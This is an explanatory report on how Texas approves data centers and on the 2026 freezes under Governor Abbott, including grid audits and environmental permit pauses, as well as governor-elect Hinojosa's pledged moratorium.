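# Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's pledge to halt data center approvals until new state laws pass

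## How data centers are approved in Texas

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott on November 3, 2026, promised during her campaign to stop approvals of new data centers in Texas until the state Legislature enacts "real protections" for residents, according to *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026). She takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the Legislature convenes, so as of early December 2026 no one has yet ordered the moratorium. A separate freeze that Abbott ordered in August and September has partly ended. State environmental regulators had resumed issuing permits by November 16, and the audit behind the stop on new grid connections is due on December 10, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

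### The Texas market

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The largest new ones hold many thousands of chips for training and running AI models. Regulators and neighbors care less about the computing than about the electricity it uses and how the chips are cooled, often with water. The industry therefore usually measures a site in megawatts (MW) rather than floor space. A 500 MW site, or half a gigawatt (GW), can draw about half the output of a large nuclear reactor at any hour of the day.

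In June 2026, The Texas Tribune counted 335 existing data centers in the state and more than 248 planned or under construction. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center count in which only Virginia has more in operation, and a CNN estimate that Texas accounts for a quarter of the country's planned AI buildout. The number of planned sites is less certain than the number of existing ones. An earlier Tribune analysis that year found that 82 sites, nearly 60 percent of those planned or under construction, were in state House districts that had backed Donald Trump and a Republican representative, which implies a total of only about 140. Some of the difference between 140 and 248 may be growth, and some probably depends on which announcements reporters count.

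Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* values active data center construction in the state at $89.5 billion. The Abilene campus of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building program, tops the list. Some of the projects are far larger than anything Texas utilities used to plan for. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a planned size of 6,400 MW for Nexus Hubbard, a site intended mostly for the AI company Anthropic, and 1,820 MW for Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County.

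Texas attracts data centers because of its plentiful energy, relatively cheap land and pro-business policy, according to Kearney and Crooks (2026) in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. That policy has meant very little control over land use outside cities and a generous sales tax exemption. Panelists at an industry conference in Virginia on election day said Texas had been the easiest place to build for years, until Abbott's September order on permits, according to Newsroom America.

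### One 500-megawatt project, step by step

No single state office decides whether a Texas data center goes ahead, as Newsroom America notes. A developer needs permission from several bodies, each with its own legal test, and often seeks these permissions at the same time. Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW campus on a ranch in north Texas, outside city limits, where Dallas-based Oncor owns the power lines.

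A data center developer first needs land, and outside cities almost no one but the landowner can refuse. Texas cities can use zoning to allow some uses of land in an area and forbid others, but counties, with few exceptions, cannot. The Texas Tribune found that developers proposed eight projects within ten months in rural Hood County, where local officials had no authority to reject any of them. In March 2026, Matt Sebesta, the Republican who heads the government of coastal Brazoria County, told angry residents that the county had virtually no way to stop a 620 MW data center with its own gas plant. County commissioners could only deny the project a tax abatement, which they did.

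A city council can block a data center inside city limits by refusing to rezone the land. In February 2026, after hours of testimony, the San Marcos city council voted 5–2 against rezoning land for a $1.5 billion data center over concerns about water. A developer who loses such a vote can still look for land outside the city, where the council has no veto. State Representative Cody Vasut, a Republican whose district includes part of Brazoria County, filed a bill in the 2025 session to let counties regulate large developments that affect health, safety or noise, but it never reached the House floor. State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican, opposes the whole idea, arguing that 254 counties and a thousand cities would give different answers and nothing would get built.

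The developer next applies to Oncor, a utility that owns power lines and earns a regulated return on them. In most of the state, such utilities do not sell electricity, so the data center buys it separately in a competitive market. Some cities own their utilities, and there the request goes to a branch of city government. The developer files an interconnection request stating how much power the site needs and when, pays for studies, and puts down a deposit toward the cost of the equipment. Kearney and Crooks reported that data centers seeking connections have paid hundreds of millions of dollars in such deposits across the state. Oncor can reject a request because it is incomplete or unfunded, but not because the neighbors dislike it, since a utility with a monopoly on the wires in its area has a duty to serve customers there.

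The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs the grid for most of the state, assesses whether the wider grid can carry another 500 MW. Its engineers model the network with the new load added and look for lines that would overload and places where voltage would sag. Studying projects one at a time worked tolerably when there were few of them. With hundreds depending on the same lines, each withdrawal or change of size changes the results for the rest. In June 2026, Texas approved a new process that begins with a group of projects ERCOT calls "Batch Zero," according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). In August, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reported that Abbott's audit had delayed that review.

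ERCOT classifies the projects in the batch before studying them. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), a blog post and therefore a weaker source than the trade press, reports that Oncor submitted 45 GW for its area. ERCOT provisionally classed 24 GW as "base load," including 10 GW already running, and the other 21 GW as "studied load." Those classifications hold only if the audit confirms what the developers told the utility. After a study of this kind, the ranch project is more likely to get a quantity of power and a date than a flat refusal. It might get 200 MW in two years and the rest once a new line is built.

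The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) regulates utilities such as Oncor and oversees the grid operator, ERCOT. It does not license data centers, but it writes the connection rules, sets the rates that pay for power lines and decides on major new transmission lines. Any of these decisions can delay a project or make it more expensive. The PUC has more direct control when a developer wants to attach a large data center to an existing power plant. It may then require the data center to cut its electricity use at certain times, or require protection for other customers against the cost of idle equipment, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* explains. If the PUC does not act on the reliability study, the arrangement is approved by default.

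If ERCOT's date is too late for the developer's customers, the developer can build a gas-fired power plant on the ranch, either to supply power until the grid connection is ready or to do without the grid altogether. The plant would need an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which also regulates emissions from the diesel or gas generators that nearly every data center keeps for outages. Mesa describes a dedicated plant of 35 turbines, producing about 750 MW, at SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley. At the same output per turbine, a little over 21 MW, the ranch would need 24 turbines to reach 500 MW, not counting spares.

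TCEQ can refuse a permit, and it may be the only state agency able to block a project that never connects to the grid. It considers only whether the project's emissions meet state and federal law, not whether the county wants a data center. TCEQ also handles the much more routine permits for stormwater runoff from construction sites, which every large project needs before building starts. Until October 2026, an automated electronic system cleared many of these permits, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune report.

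How a data center gets water depends heavily on its site. A campus near a town usually signs a contract with the city or a local water supplier, which can decline to sell. On a remote ranch, the developer may drill wells instead. Texas law treats groundwater as the landowner's property, and the only body likely to limit pumping is a local groundwater conservation district, where one exists. Taking water from a river requires a water right from TCEQ. The Texas Water Development Board (TWDB) plans the state's long-term supply and is carrying out the water part of Abbott's audit, but it does not grant permission to use water. The cooling system matters as much as the source. A "closed-loop" system takes in a large volume of water at the start and reuses it for years, which makes a contract easier to get.

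Finally, developers can seek tax incentives, though no project legally needs them. Counties and cities can offer an abatement, which is a temporary cut in property tax, or refuse one, as Brazoria County did. Somervell County has an abatement deal with Amazon for a 600 MW data center. Refusing an abatement makes a project more expensive and may send it to a nearby county where commissioners might grant one.

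For a rural site, then, the state has power over the grid connection and the TCEQ permits, but little else. Abbott's freeze relied on those two powers. According to Bickerton, Hinojosa told a television station before the election that her moratorium would cover "any new permits." That clearly includes TCEQ permits, but it is less clear what it would mean for a grid connection, which depends on studies and contracts and is not a permit in the ordinary sense.

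### Senate Bill 6

Most of the current rules for connecting large customers come from Senate Bill 6, which the Legislature passed on May 29, 2025, and Abbott signed on June 20, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). Lawmakers were reacting to ERCOT's forecast that demand would grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, compared with a 2024 peak of 86 GW, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). If even part of that growth didn't happen, utilities might build lines for customers who never connected, and the remaining customers would pay for them.

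The law applies to "large loads," defined as customers requesting more than 75 MW at a single site. As interpreted in Foley's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, the law allows the PUC to lower this threshold but not raise it. The ranch project's load is more than six times the threshold. An ordinary factory or small data center falls below it and connects under older, simpler rules.

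Such a customer must pay at least $100,000 for the first screening study and show that it controls the site. It must also give financial security for the equipment the utility will build for it. According to COMPASS (2025), a policy guide from the University of Texas, lawmakers told the PUC to write rules under which large customers help pay the utility's interconnection costs, but only for agreements made after the law took effect. The law also gives the PUC until the end of 2026 to amend its rules on how households and big users share the cost of the whole transmission network, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service.

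The disclosure requirement is aimed at phantom demand. A developer who wants one campus may request power for it from several utilities and keep whichever site gets power soonest. The bill as introduced in the Texas Legislature required a large customer to tell the utility whether it was "pursuing a duplicate request for electric service" inside or outside Texas. The law as passed still requires customers to disclose competing requests but does not forbid them, so its effect depends on how utilities and ERCOT use the answers. If developers answer truthfully, utilities and ERCOT can discount the duplicates in their planning.

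Senate Bill 6 also changes what happens when power runs short. In a severe emergency, ERCOT orders utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment or procedures that let the utility cut them off too, so that data centers lose power along with the surrounding homes. ERCOT must also set up a service, meant to act earlier, through which customers of 75 MW or more reduce their demand with at least 24 hours' notice and keep it down throughout an energy emergency, according to Mondaq. A data center can comply by shifting work to another region or by running its backup generators, which are subject to TCEQ's air rules.

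### Texas outside ERCOT

According to a Texas House analysis of the bill, these connection standards apply in the "ERCOT power region," which does not cover all of Texas. ERCOT manages about 90 percent of the state's power, according to CultureMap Houston's *ERCOT braces for record-breaking power demand across Texas this summer* (2026). El Paso and the far west are on the western U.S. grid. Much of the Panhandle and a strip of northeast Texas around Longview and Texarkana belong to the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across the central plains. The southeastern corner around Beaumont is part of the Midcontinent system, which extends up the Mississippi valley to Canada.

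In the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, the PUC still regulates the local utility's retail rates, but a different grid operator studies a data center's connection, under federal oversight. An order to ERCOT to stop connecting data centers would therefore not affect a project in El Paso. TCEQ's permits cover the entire state, but a grid connection is usually harder for a developer to replace than a permit.

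### The sales tax exemption

In 2015, Abbott signed House Bill 2712, which created a 20-year exemption from sales and use tax on eligible purchases for large data center projects, according to Mesa. The state's rate is 6.25 percent, so an operator saves $62.5 million on every $1 billion of servers and other eligible equipment. Operators replace AI chips within a few years as they become outdated, and replacements bought during the 20 years are also exempt. Projects qualify by meeting conditions set in the law, so no official judges whether a particular data center is worth the lost revenue.

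The Texas Tribune reported in 2026 that the exemption will cost the state $3.2 billion over two years. At the state sales tax rate, that is roughly $51 billion in untaxed purchases. Cities and counties give up another $1 billion in local taxes from data centers in return for minimal job guarantees, according to a November headline in The Gilmer Mirror.

How much of this is a real loss depends on how many of the projects would have come anyway, which neither sum measures. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told a Texas House committee in March 2026 that data centers bring substantial property tax revenue for schools and public works. He added that in Virginia they return $26 for every dollar they use in services. That is an industry figure from another state, and it concerns local budgets, while the sales tax exemption reduces state revenue. Cheap land and quick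 access to power would draw some developers to Texas without any tax break, but the exemption may well decide the few projects for which Texas and another state are otherwise closely matched.

### The queue and the grid

The most often quoted figure about Texas data centers is the size of ERCOT's interconnection queue, the list of large customers that have asked to connect. The queue stood at 439 GW in May 2026, and data centers made up about 89 percent of it, according to The Texas Tribune. By early August, Walton was reporting an estimate of 474 GW. Kearney and Crooks gave a more cautious figure at that time of "more than 400 gigawatts," roughly enough to power the entire US South.

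ERCOT's record for actual demand is about a fifth of that, at 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. This is consistent with a local news report from that morning, *Texas likely sets new power demand record during extreme heat* (Barker, 2026), which put demand at an unofficial 87.4 GW before the hot afternoon. Average demand is lower, and was 74.5 GW over the record week of August 22, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026).

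Nobody expects Texas to build everything in the queue, which would require a second grid five times the size of the first. The queue grows so large because filing a request costs little compared with the value of a site with guaranteed power. A developer who files for the same 500 MW campus in four places adds 2,000 MW to the total but will use only 500 MW. Other developers have no customer and hope to sell the site, with its place in line, to a technology company. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reported that James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, blamed "speculation from developers" for overstated queues across the country and especially in ERCOT. Vistra earns more when demand rises, so Burke had no evident commercial reason to play down the number, although the remark may also have reassured shareholders who feared a moratorium.

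Oncor had 795 large-load requests on September 30, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is more than three times the number of planned data centers that The Texas Tribune had found in the entire state. Data centers accounted for 293 GW of the requests and other industry for 19 GW. Oncor put 45 GW, about a seventh of the total, into Batch Zero.

Other estimates of how much of the queue is real fall in a similar range, though they measure different things. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, calculated that Abbott's audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. That is about a tenth of the August queue. ERCOT's long-term forecast has peak demand reaching 154 GW by 2035, DiGangi reported. That allows for about 63 GW of growth from all sources, including new residents. In July, Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*,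 reported a steeper projection in which demand doubles by 2032. Even that would add only about 90 GW, or a fifth of the queue.

Limited power supply also constrains both serious developers and speculators, and many of their projects would wait years under any governor. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking connection will have no matching generation online by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

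A stop on approvals would thus hold up some tens of gigawatts that developers might otherwise build in the next several years, along with hundreds more that mostly exist only on paper. An ERCOT audit may soon provide a better count. By November 5, ERCOT had received answers from 433 of the 465 projects it questioned, Mesa reported, and the PUC plans to discuss the findings on December 17.

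## Governor Abbott's move from recruiting data centers to freezing approvals

In November 2025, Abbott and Google announced that the company would invest $40 billion in Texas. Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development." Foxhall (2026) quoted the phrase eleven months later in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. By then, Abbott had ordered state agencies to stop approving grid connections and environmental permits for data centers.

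### Hill County's construction ban

In the months after the Google announcement, Abbott kept promoting the industry, while his office said it was sensitive to concerns about resources and quality of life, according to The Texas Tribune. Local governments considered restrictions before he acted. In February 2026, commissioners in Hood County twice voted down a countywide moratorium after Senator Bettencourt warned them that they had no legal power to pass one. Bettencourt also asked the state attorney general, Ken Paxton, to investigate any county that did. A Quinnipiac poll in March found that 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community.

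Commissioners in Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, still voted 3–2 on May 12, 2026, to ban construction of new data centers outside city limits for one year. The ban also covered energy storage projects, according to Insurance Journal. The Texas Tribune reported that it appeared to be the first such ban by a Texas county.

The commissioners cited public health and safety. Residents had complained about a 300-acre project that Provident Data Centers, a Dallas developer, proposed near Hillsboro, and worried about noise and the demand on water and electricity. Developers do not have to tell a county their plans, so County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county government, had heard of at least eight projects only from farmers who had sold land. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said the industry had found a state with "limited regulations, limited enforcement, limited code," and that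 the county needed time to study the effects. Developers' representatives replied that they were bringing money for schools and roads. Some had called Holcomb as late as ten o'clock the night before to ask him to vote no.

The county attorney, David Holmes, warned before the vote that a moratorium could lead to a lawsuit. Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, said it was unsettled whether a Texas county may impose one, because no court had decided a good test case. He thought Hill County had a fairly strong legal position because its ban had an end date and the commissioners had tied it to a study of health and safety.

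A developer sued for $100 million in damages, and in early June the commissioners rescinded the ban, as FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* reported. They replaced it with a checklist for large developments, so the ban never became a test case. In Angelina County, in east Texas, County Judge Keith Wright told residents who opposed a project near Lufkin, "We have no authority to do a moratorium," and the court advised them to contact their state lawmakers. San Marcos did pass a moratorium that June, the first by a Texas city, but cities have zoning powers that counties lack.

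Holcomb had said he hoped state leaders would read Hill County's vote as "a plea for help" rather than defiance. Abbott's office declined to comment at the time.

### The June letter and the new connection rules

On June 10, four weeks after the Hill County vote, Abbott wrote to Thomas Gleeson, the PUC's chairman, and Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive. He instructed the two agencies to take some steps that existing law already allowed, none of which stopped any data center projects, and described a larger set of changes that only the Legislature could make.

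Abbott's main instruction was for the PUC to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). He also told the PUC to start work by July 31 on lowering what households pay for transmission. The PUC and ERCOT were to send him a joint memorandum by July 17 on what they had done so far to keep data centers from adding to Texans' costs and risks. Much of this overlapped with Senate Bill 6, which already required the PUC to write rules on connection costs and to revisit transmission charges by the end of 2026. Abbott wanted the work to start earlier and data centers to pay the full cost, whereas the law referred to sharing it.

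For the 2027 session, Abbott proposed laws that would require new data centers to add power generation to the grid, pay for their own connections, use closed-loop water systems and report their electricity and water use every year. The state would also set standards for noise and similar nuisances. He asked lawmakers to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers, including the 20-year exemption for large projects that he had signed into law in 2015. He did not propose any new powers for counties, although counties across Texas had been arguing that they lacked the authority to regulate such projects.

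Cal Jillson, a political scientist interviewed by FOX 4, saw the letter as a way to protect other Republicans. He said Abbott had $130 million in campaign money and would "win easily," but that weaker candidates further down the ballot might take the blame for the buildout. Abbott lost, though Jillson was right that the issue had become a danger to the party.

The PUC approved ERCOT's Batch Zero rules the same month. ERCOT had wanted them because its old procedure "really was not designed for the volume" of requests, as ERCOT's Jeff Billo put it in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (Cobler, 2026). So many developers were applying prematurely that ERCOT considered its own forecasts wrong. Those forecasts implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years. The new rules required developers of large projects to supply more detailed information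 before their projects could advance. They applied only to the first group of projects, and the agencies were still drafting permanent rules for the rest of the queue when Abbott intervened again.

Gleeson, the regulator Abbott was relying on, answered the June letter on July 17. According to The Texas Tribune, he listed the steps the agencies had already taken and asked the Legislature for more authority over the industry. Also in July, Abbott called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods (Medeiros, 2026, *Abbott Orders Audit of Texas Data Centers, Pausing Future Grid Connections*), which went further than anything in the June letter.

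### The August 3 order on grid connections

On August 3, three months before the election, Abbott (2026) wrote to Gleeson and Vegas a second time. He warned that the growth in requests to join the grid could endanger its stability. He directed the PUC and ERCOT to verify and audit every data center in the interconnection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward," and to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply.

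Abbott also listed five kinds of information that the agencies had to collect from each project:

- Public money: all state and local tax incentives, grants, abatements and other aid that the project has received or expects.
- Power: projected annual and peak consumption, and any progress toward on-site generation, including the type of plant.
- Water: projected annual and peak use, the source, and the cooling technology.
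- Effects on neighbors: measures to limit noise and light, distance from property lines, traffic improvements and emergency planning.
- Ownership: who owns the project and who controls it.

Unlike the check on the grid, these questions were meant to inform the laws Abbott planned to seek in 2027. The letter sets no limits on water use, noise or the size of tax breaks. As it is worded, a developer could lose a connection for refusing to answer or for breaking an existing rule, but probably not for giving an answer the governor disliked. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, suspected that simply asking some of the questions was meant to change behavior, according to KEDT's *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026).

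Abbott justified the audit by citing the failure of an earlier survey. State law requires the PUC to collect figures on data centers' water and power use, share them with TWDB and the environmental regulators, and report to the governor and the Legislature's budget board by the end of the year. The PUC notified 377 companies, and 28 replied. Representative Brad Buckley, a Republican from Salado, called the response "pretty pathetic" at a hearing in June.

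The order immediately led ERCOT to postpone the transmission study for Batch Zero. More than 1,800 projects were in the queue at the time, and on the day of the order it was unclear whether Abbott wanted all of them audited or only those in the batch.

The order did not cover several kinds of project. Data centers already in operation could carry on as before, as the law firm Linklaters pointed out. Projects that supply their own power did not need the approval that Abbott had stopped, and TechSpot described them as exempt. The order also did not apply outside ERCOT's territory, including in El Paso, where developers are building several large data centers. The letter that the agencies received concerns approvals, and it did not halt construction. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), however, announced that the audit had to be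 complete "before any data center project moves forward," which a resident might well have taken to mean that construction would stop.

Abbott's freeze had no set end date. It was to last as long as the audit, and nobody knew in August how long that would be. Hinojosa complained that such a pause could be over in a day. In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul had ordered a year-long pause in July on construction of the largest data centers.

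Sid Miller, the state agriculture commissioner and a fellow Republican, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" without action by the Legislature. Miller had lost that year's primary to a challenger whom Abbott endorsed, but people without that grievance shared his doubt. Beth Garza, a consultant and former independent watchdog for ERCOT, could not see how Abbott would impose the requirements without new laws. Garza called the order "very disruptive" and added that "frankly, that's probably the point." The advocacy group Public Citizen noted that the Legislature would not meet for five months, so a new law might have no effect for nearly a year. Both Public Citizen and Miller asked for a special session, which only the governor can call, but Abbott did not call one before the election.

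Eduardo Leal, the Abbott campaign's press secretary, said the pressure was already working and that the June letter had led Amazon, Google and Microsoft to embrace the governor's standards. He said the goal was to lower costs for Texans and make data centers "pay their own way." The standards would become law in 2027, since Abbott had pledged to make data centers a priority of that session and to end their tax breaks. On this account, the August order only had to keep new projects off the grid while the state gathered the facts lawmakers needed. It did not have to settle how much water or power a data center should use. That answers part of Garza's objection, but it does not explain what would have held developers to the standards between the end of the audit and the passage of a law, a gap of at least several months.

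A simpler explanation for the timing is political. Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, thought Abbott might be trying to raise turnout among rural Republicans, many of whom saw little economic benefit from data centers in their counties. Rural respondents were the most likely to oppose a local data center in a University of Texas poll that KEDT cited. E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* reported that Abbott had lost support over data centers and plans for extra-high-voltage lines across rural land.

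### The September 21 order on environmental permits

Developers could still avoid the August order by building a gas plant on site and not connecting to the grid. Abbott largely closed off that option on September 21. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that he told Kelly Keel, TCEQ's executive director, that until ERCOT and TWDB finished their audits, "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects." His stated reason was that TCEQ would have to consider the audits' findings when ruling on later applications.

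This was broader than the first order, issued in August. It covered air permits for gas plants and backup generators as well as stormwater permits for construction, and it applied in El Paso and the other areas that order had left out. Developers who already held the necessary permits could still build.

TCEQ was slow to apply the order. On October 19, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a research group, published a list of permits that had continued to advance. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) put the total at 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Foxhall described more than a dozen examples, at least six of them new stormwater permits. The two counts are probably compatible, since one project can involve several actions, and advancing a review is less serious than issuing a permit that lets a developer start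 digging. Kathryn Guerra, who runs Public Citizen's TCEQ campaign, said the agency's own data showed "business as usual."

On the day the list came out, TCEQ's interim executive director wrote to Abbott that the agency had paused permits for construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers." That wording was somewhat narrower than Abbott's order, which was to stop all permits "related to" data centers. A day later a spokesman, Ryan Vise, said TCEQ had suspended the stormwater permits on the list. The Gilmer Mirror reported that the agency then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants send in paper forms for staff to read. The software had probably been clearing applications without anyone checking whether they were for data centers. If so, the freeze on stormwater permits had little effect in its first month.

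Abbott also took action that autumn to penalize data centers retroactively for water violations, according to Kearney and Crooks. They name no company, fine or responsible agency, so it is hard to tell whether he did more than threaten penalties. Any penalties would be separate from the freeze on approvals.

### Whether Abbott imposed a moratorium

News reports differ on whether Abbott's orders amount to a moratorium. The Texas Tribune called the August order a moratorium the day Abbott issued it, and called the September order an extension of that moratorium. Kearney and Crooks wrote for Reuters the day after the election that Abbott "did not issue a formal moratorium," although the same article describes a halt to grid connections and a temporary ban on air permits.

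In his August 3 letter, Abbott called his instruction a directive and did not use the word "moratorium." The word is still a fair name for each order, since each officially and temporarily stopped a particular kind of approval. Neither was a moratorium on data centers themselves, because a developer that already had a connection agreement and permits could keep building. Unlike Hill County's ban, the orders had no fixed term and would lapse when the state finished collecting information, whatever the information showed. The law firm Jones Day described the August order similarly in the title of its client note, *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). Reuters was contrasting Abbott's orders with Hinojosa's promise to ban all approvals until the Legislature passes new laws, and that contrast is accurate even if "formal" is a loose word for it.

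### The audits and the end of the permit freeze

ERCOT had planned to check some projects for Batch Zero before Abbott's order. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that his letter changed the timetable and added questions. The estimate of up to 300 projects dates from mid-August. A month later, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported that ERCOT was preparing to question that many. The final number was 465 projects, about a quarter of the 1,800 in the queue. ERCOT evidently took Abbott's phrase about data centers "advancing" through the process to exclude the many that had done little more than file a request.

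The audit consists of a community impact survey, whose questions ERCOT published on September 18, and a check on whether large projects are ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). The readiness check matters more for the grid because the Batch Zero classifications depend on it. Officials said on August 20 that they hoped to finish by December and warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

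By November 5, 93 percent of the 465 projects had answered the survey. About 7 percent of companies had answered the PUC's earlier survey. The two groups are not identical, but the most likely reason for the difference is that developers who did not respond could now lose their grid connection. ERCOT told the PUC that it had enough responses for "a statistically meaningful analysis."

On November 13, ten days after Abbott lost, his office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. TCEQ then resumed its normal permit reviews, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). This is Abbott's only known change to the freeze since the election, and it is hard to reconcile with his September letter, in which he told TCEQ to wait until the ERCOT and TWDB audits were complete. ERCOT had collected its answers but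 would not report on them until December 10, and the notice, as Foxhall described it, did not cover TWDB's work on water. Abbott had also argued that TCEQ needed the audits' findings to judge applications, but the agency resumed its reviews without them.

TCEQ's spokesperson, Laura Lopez, said the agency would evaluate applications under all applicable state and federal laws. Public Citizen called on the agency's commissioners to resign, and Guerra objected that nobody had shared the results with the affected communities or explained how they would affect permit decisions. Abbott's office did not immediately respond to the Tribune's questions. One reading is that the freeze was a campaign measure that Abbott dropped once it had failed. His office could reply that the September letter also mentioned waiting until ERCOT "completes its review," and that the part of the review about communities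 was, in a sense, complete.

The August letter stopped new grid connections until ERCOT finishes an audit, which it has not yet done. The notice to TCEQ did not end that stop. It is less clear when TWDB's part ends. The PUC's separate report on water and power use, which draws on the survey that few companies answered, is due by the end of December.

As of early December, ERCOT had published no findings about individual projects. KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT was asking developers for permission to release their answers, including details on water use, electricity demand and noise levels. Only six of the more than 400 projects had agreed by December 3, according to Foxhall's *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (2026). Unless many more agree, the December 10 report will probably give statewide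 totals, and a Hill County resident who wants to know how much water the data center near Hillsboro would use may still have to ask the developer.

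## What Hinojosa promised during the campaign

Gina Hinojosa, a lawyer and former president of the Austin school board, has represented an Austin district in the Texas House since 2017. She built her campaign for governor around public schools and the cost of living. Candidates were not yet talking about data centers when she entered the race in 2025, according to an Associated Press story excerpted in her campaign's press roundup, *Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature*. Between June and October 2026, she went from criticizing the industry's tax breaks to promising to halt data center approvals herself.

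### Her statements from June to November

Hinojosa answered Abbott's June letter to regulators in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Reversal*, which began "Nice try." She argued that data centers were moving to Texas because of a tax break he had helped create, and that their owners, "the richest men in the world," should pay for the buildings themselves. She did not ask Abbott to stop any projects.

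In July she spent a weekend in the Panhandle, where she held public meetings in Lubbock and Amarillo and visited one of the world's largest planned data center sites. She told a town hall that the "Wild West" of data centers would stop when she was governor, and promised a detailed policy within days. She presented it on July 23 at an online press conference with residents of Granbury, Lubbock and El Paso. According to her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, she urged Abbott to sign an emergency executive order imposing a moratorium until the Legislature met. She also listed six laws she wanted and noted that he could call a special session to pass them. She said Abbott "has the power to do it today."

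Hinojosa argued against waiting until January because Abbott, by announcing rules for the following year, was giving developers a year to get their projects in first. The worry is reasonable, since a developer who expects to lose a tax exemption in 2027 has good reason to apply for it in 2026. At a state Senate hearing the next week, the comptroller's office disclosed that 138 facilities were tax-exempt, according to her campaign's *Texas Senate Hearing Reveals Abbott’s Power to Defend Data Center Madness* (2026). The office had certified 59 data centers in 2026 alone, though the AI boom could explain that number even if no developers were rushing to beat a deadline.

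According to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2026) carried on July 24, Hinojosa said that as governor she would block a data center's permit if the project was a bad deal for Texans or if residents had not had a say. That implies judging projects one at a time, whereas a moratorium stops all projects, good or bad.

When Abbott stopped new grid connections on August 3, Hinojosa dismissed the order as "another strongly worded letter" and said his pause "could be for one day." In her campaign's *Hinojosa on Abbott's Data Center Political Theater*, she repeated her call for a moratorium until the Legislature met to enact "real protections." Towery (2026) reported in *Abbott Won't Commit to Special Session on Data Centers* that Abbott would not commit to a special session.

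On August 11, after data center companies praised Abbott's standards, Hinojosa replied that "guidelines from the governor aren't laws." She asked what would happen when a company did not comply, and what would happen on November 4, the day after the election. In her statement, *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan*, she cited the companies' approval as evidence that the rules suited them. That is weak evidence, because a company may also welcome a rule it already follows, or one that keeps out speculators. Her question about enforcement was harder to answer, since Abbott said he needed the Legislature to turn the standards into law.

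Her website went further and called a temporary moratorium "a scam," because Abbott would probably lift it on November 4. Her campaign's *Data Centers* page shows that the moratorium she wanted was also temporary, but she objected to one that the governor could end without any new law. In *Texas Dem Gubernatorial Candidate*, an interview clip posted by the video service Grabien, she said, "we have to pass laws. That's the way this works." Her prediction was roughly right for environmental permits, which Abbott allowed to resume ten days after he lost, but wrong for grid connections, which were still on hold in early December.

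Hinojosa returned to the subject on October 13 at a press conference in Dallas, covered in *'People are big mad in Texas'* (Rains, 2026). Six days later, environmental groups published their list of permits that had advanced despite Abbott's September order, and she made those permits a main argument of the campaign's last two weeks. In her campaign's October 22 release, *Abbott Scrambles After Data Center Pause Exposed as Lie* (2026), she accused him of announcing "a fake pause to try and save his political career." The release cited 35 permits issued to data centers, but Baddour had counted permitting actions, not all of which were permits. Her campaign also pointed out, more accurately, that the state environmental commission, TCEQ, had suspended at least 17 permits once the list was public.

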